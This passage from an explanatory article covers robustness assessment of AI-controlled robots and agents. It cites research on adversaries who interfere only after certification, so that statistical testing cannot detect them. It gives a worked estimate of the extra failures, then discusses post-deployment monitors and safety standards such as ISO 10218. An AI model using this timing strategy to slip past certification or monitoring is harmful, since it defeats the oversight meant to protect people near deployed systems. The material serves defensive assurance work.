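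It makes sense to keep at least one measurement out of training and model selection, and to run full tests on a few randomly chosen policies after each major change. If the correlation between the cheap checks and the full tests has fallen since the last round, the old cut-off no longer means the same thing.

### Attackers who wait until testing ends

An attacker who knows how an assessment works can also adapt to it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an attacker who interferes only after the system has been certified. Until then, the tester sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no statistical test can tell the two apart.

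Suppose a robot fails 5% of its tasks normally and 50% under attack, and the assessment certifies unattacked robots 95% of the time. If nobody monitors the next 100 tasks, an attacker who waits until after the assessment can cause an average of 100 × (0.50 − 0.05) × 0.95 ≈ 43 extra failures. A longer or stricter assessment reduces this number only if it certifies fewer unattacked robots.

The proof depends on what the tester observes and how long the attacker keeps access, not on the type of policy. However, Singh's experiments used language models to control simulated robots and software agents, and didn't test VLA policies. The result also applies mainly to assessments that wait for failures to occur. A full adversarial evaluation supplies its own attacks, so it can find a weakness that a real attacker hasn't used yet, although it covers only the attacks the evaluators tried.

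Singh recommends continued monitoring, with the power to withdraw certification. In an experiment with software agents, a monitor that stopped an agent after too many violations cut violations by about two-thirds but also halved the number of tasks carried out. For a physical robot, the monitor would have to act before an irreversible accident.

Existing rules call for some of this. Singh cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for monitoring after deployment, and Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires it from providers of high-risk systems. For industrial robots, Li and colleagues point to ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which set requirements for force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. These protections help even if the forecast of the policy's robustness is wrong. For example, a force limit reduces the harm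 from a bad movement whether a printed patch, a misspelled instruction or an ordinary mistake caused it.
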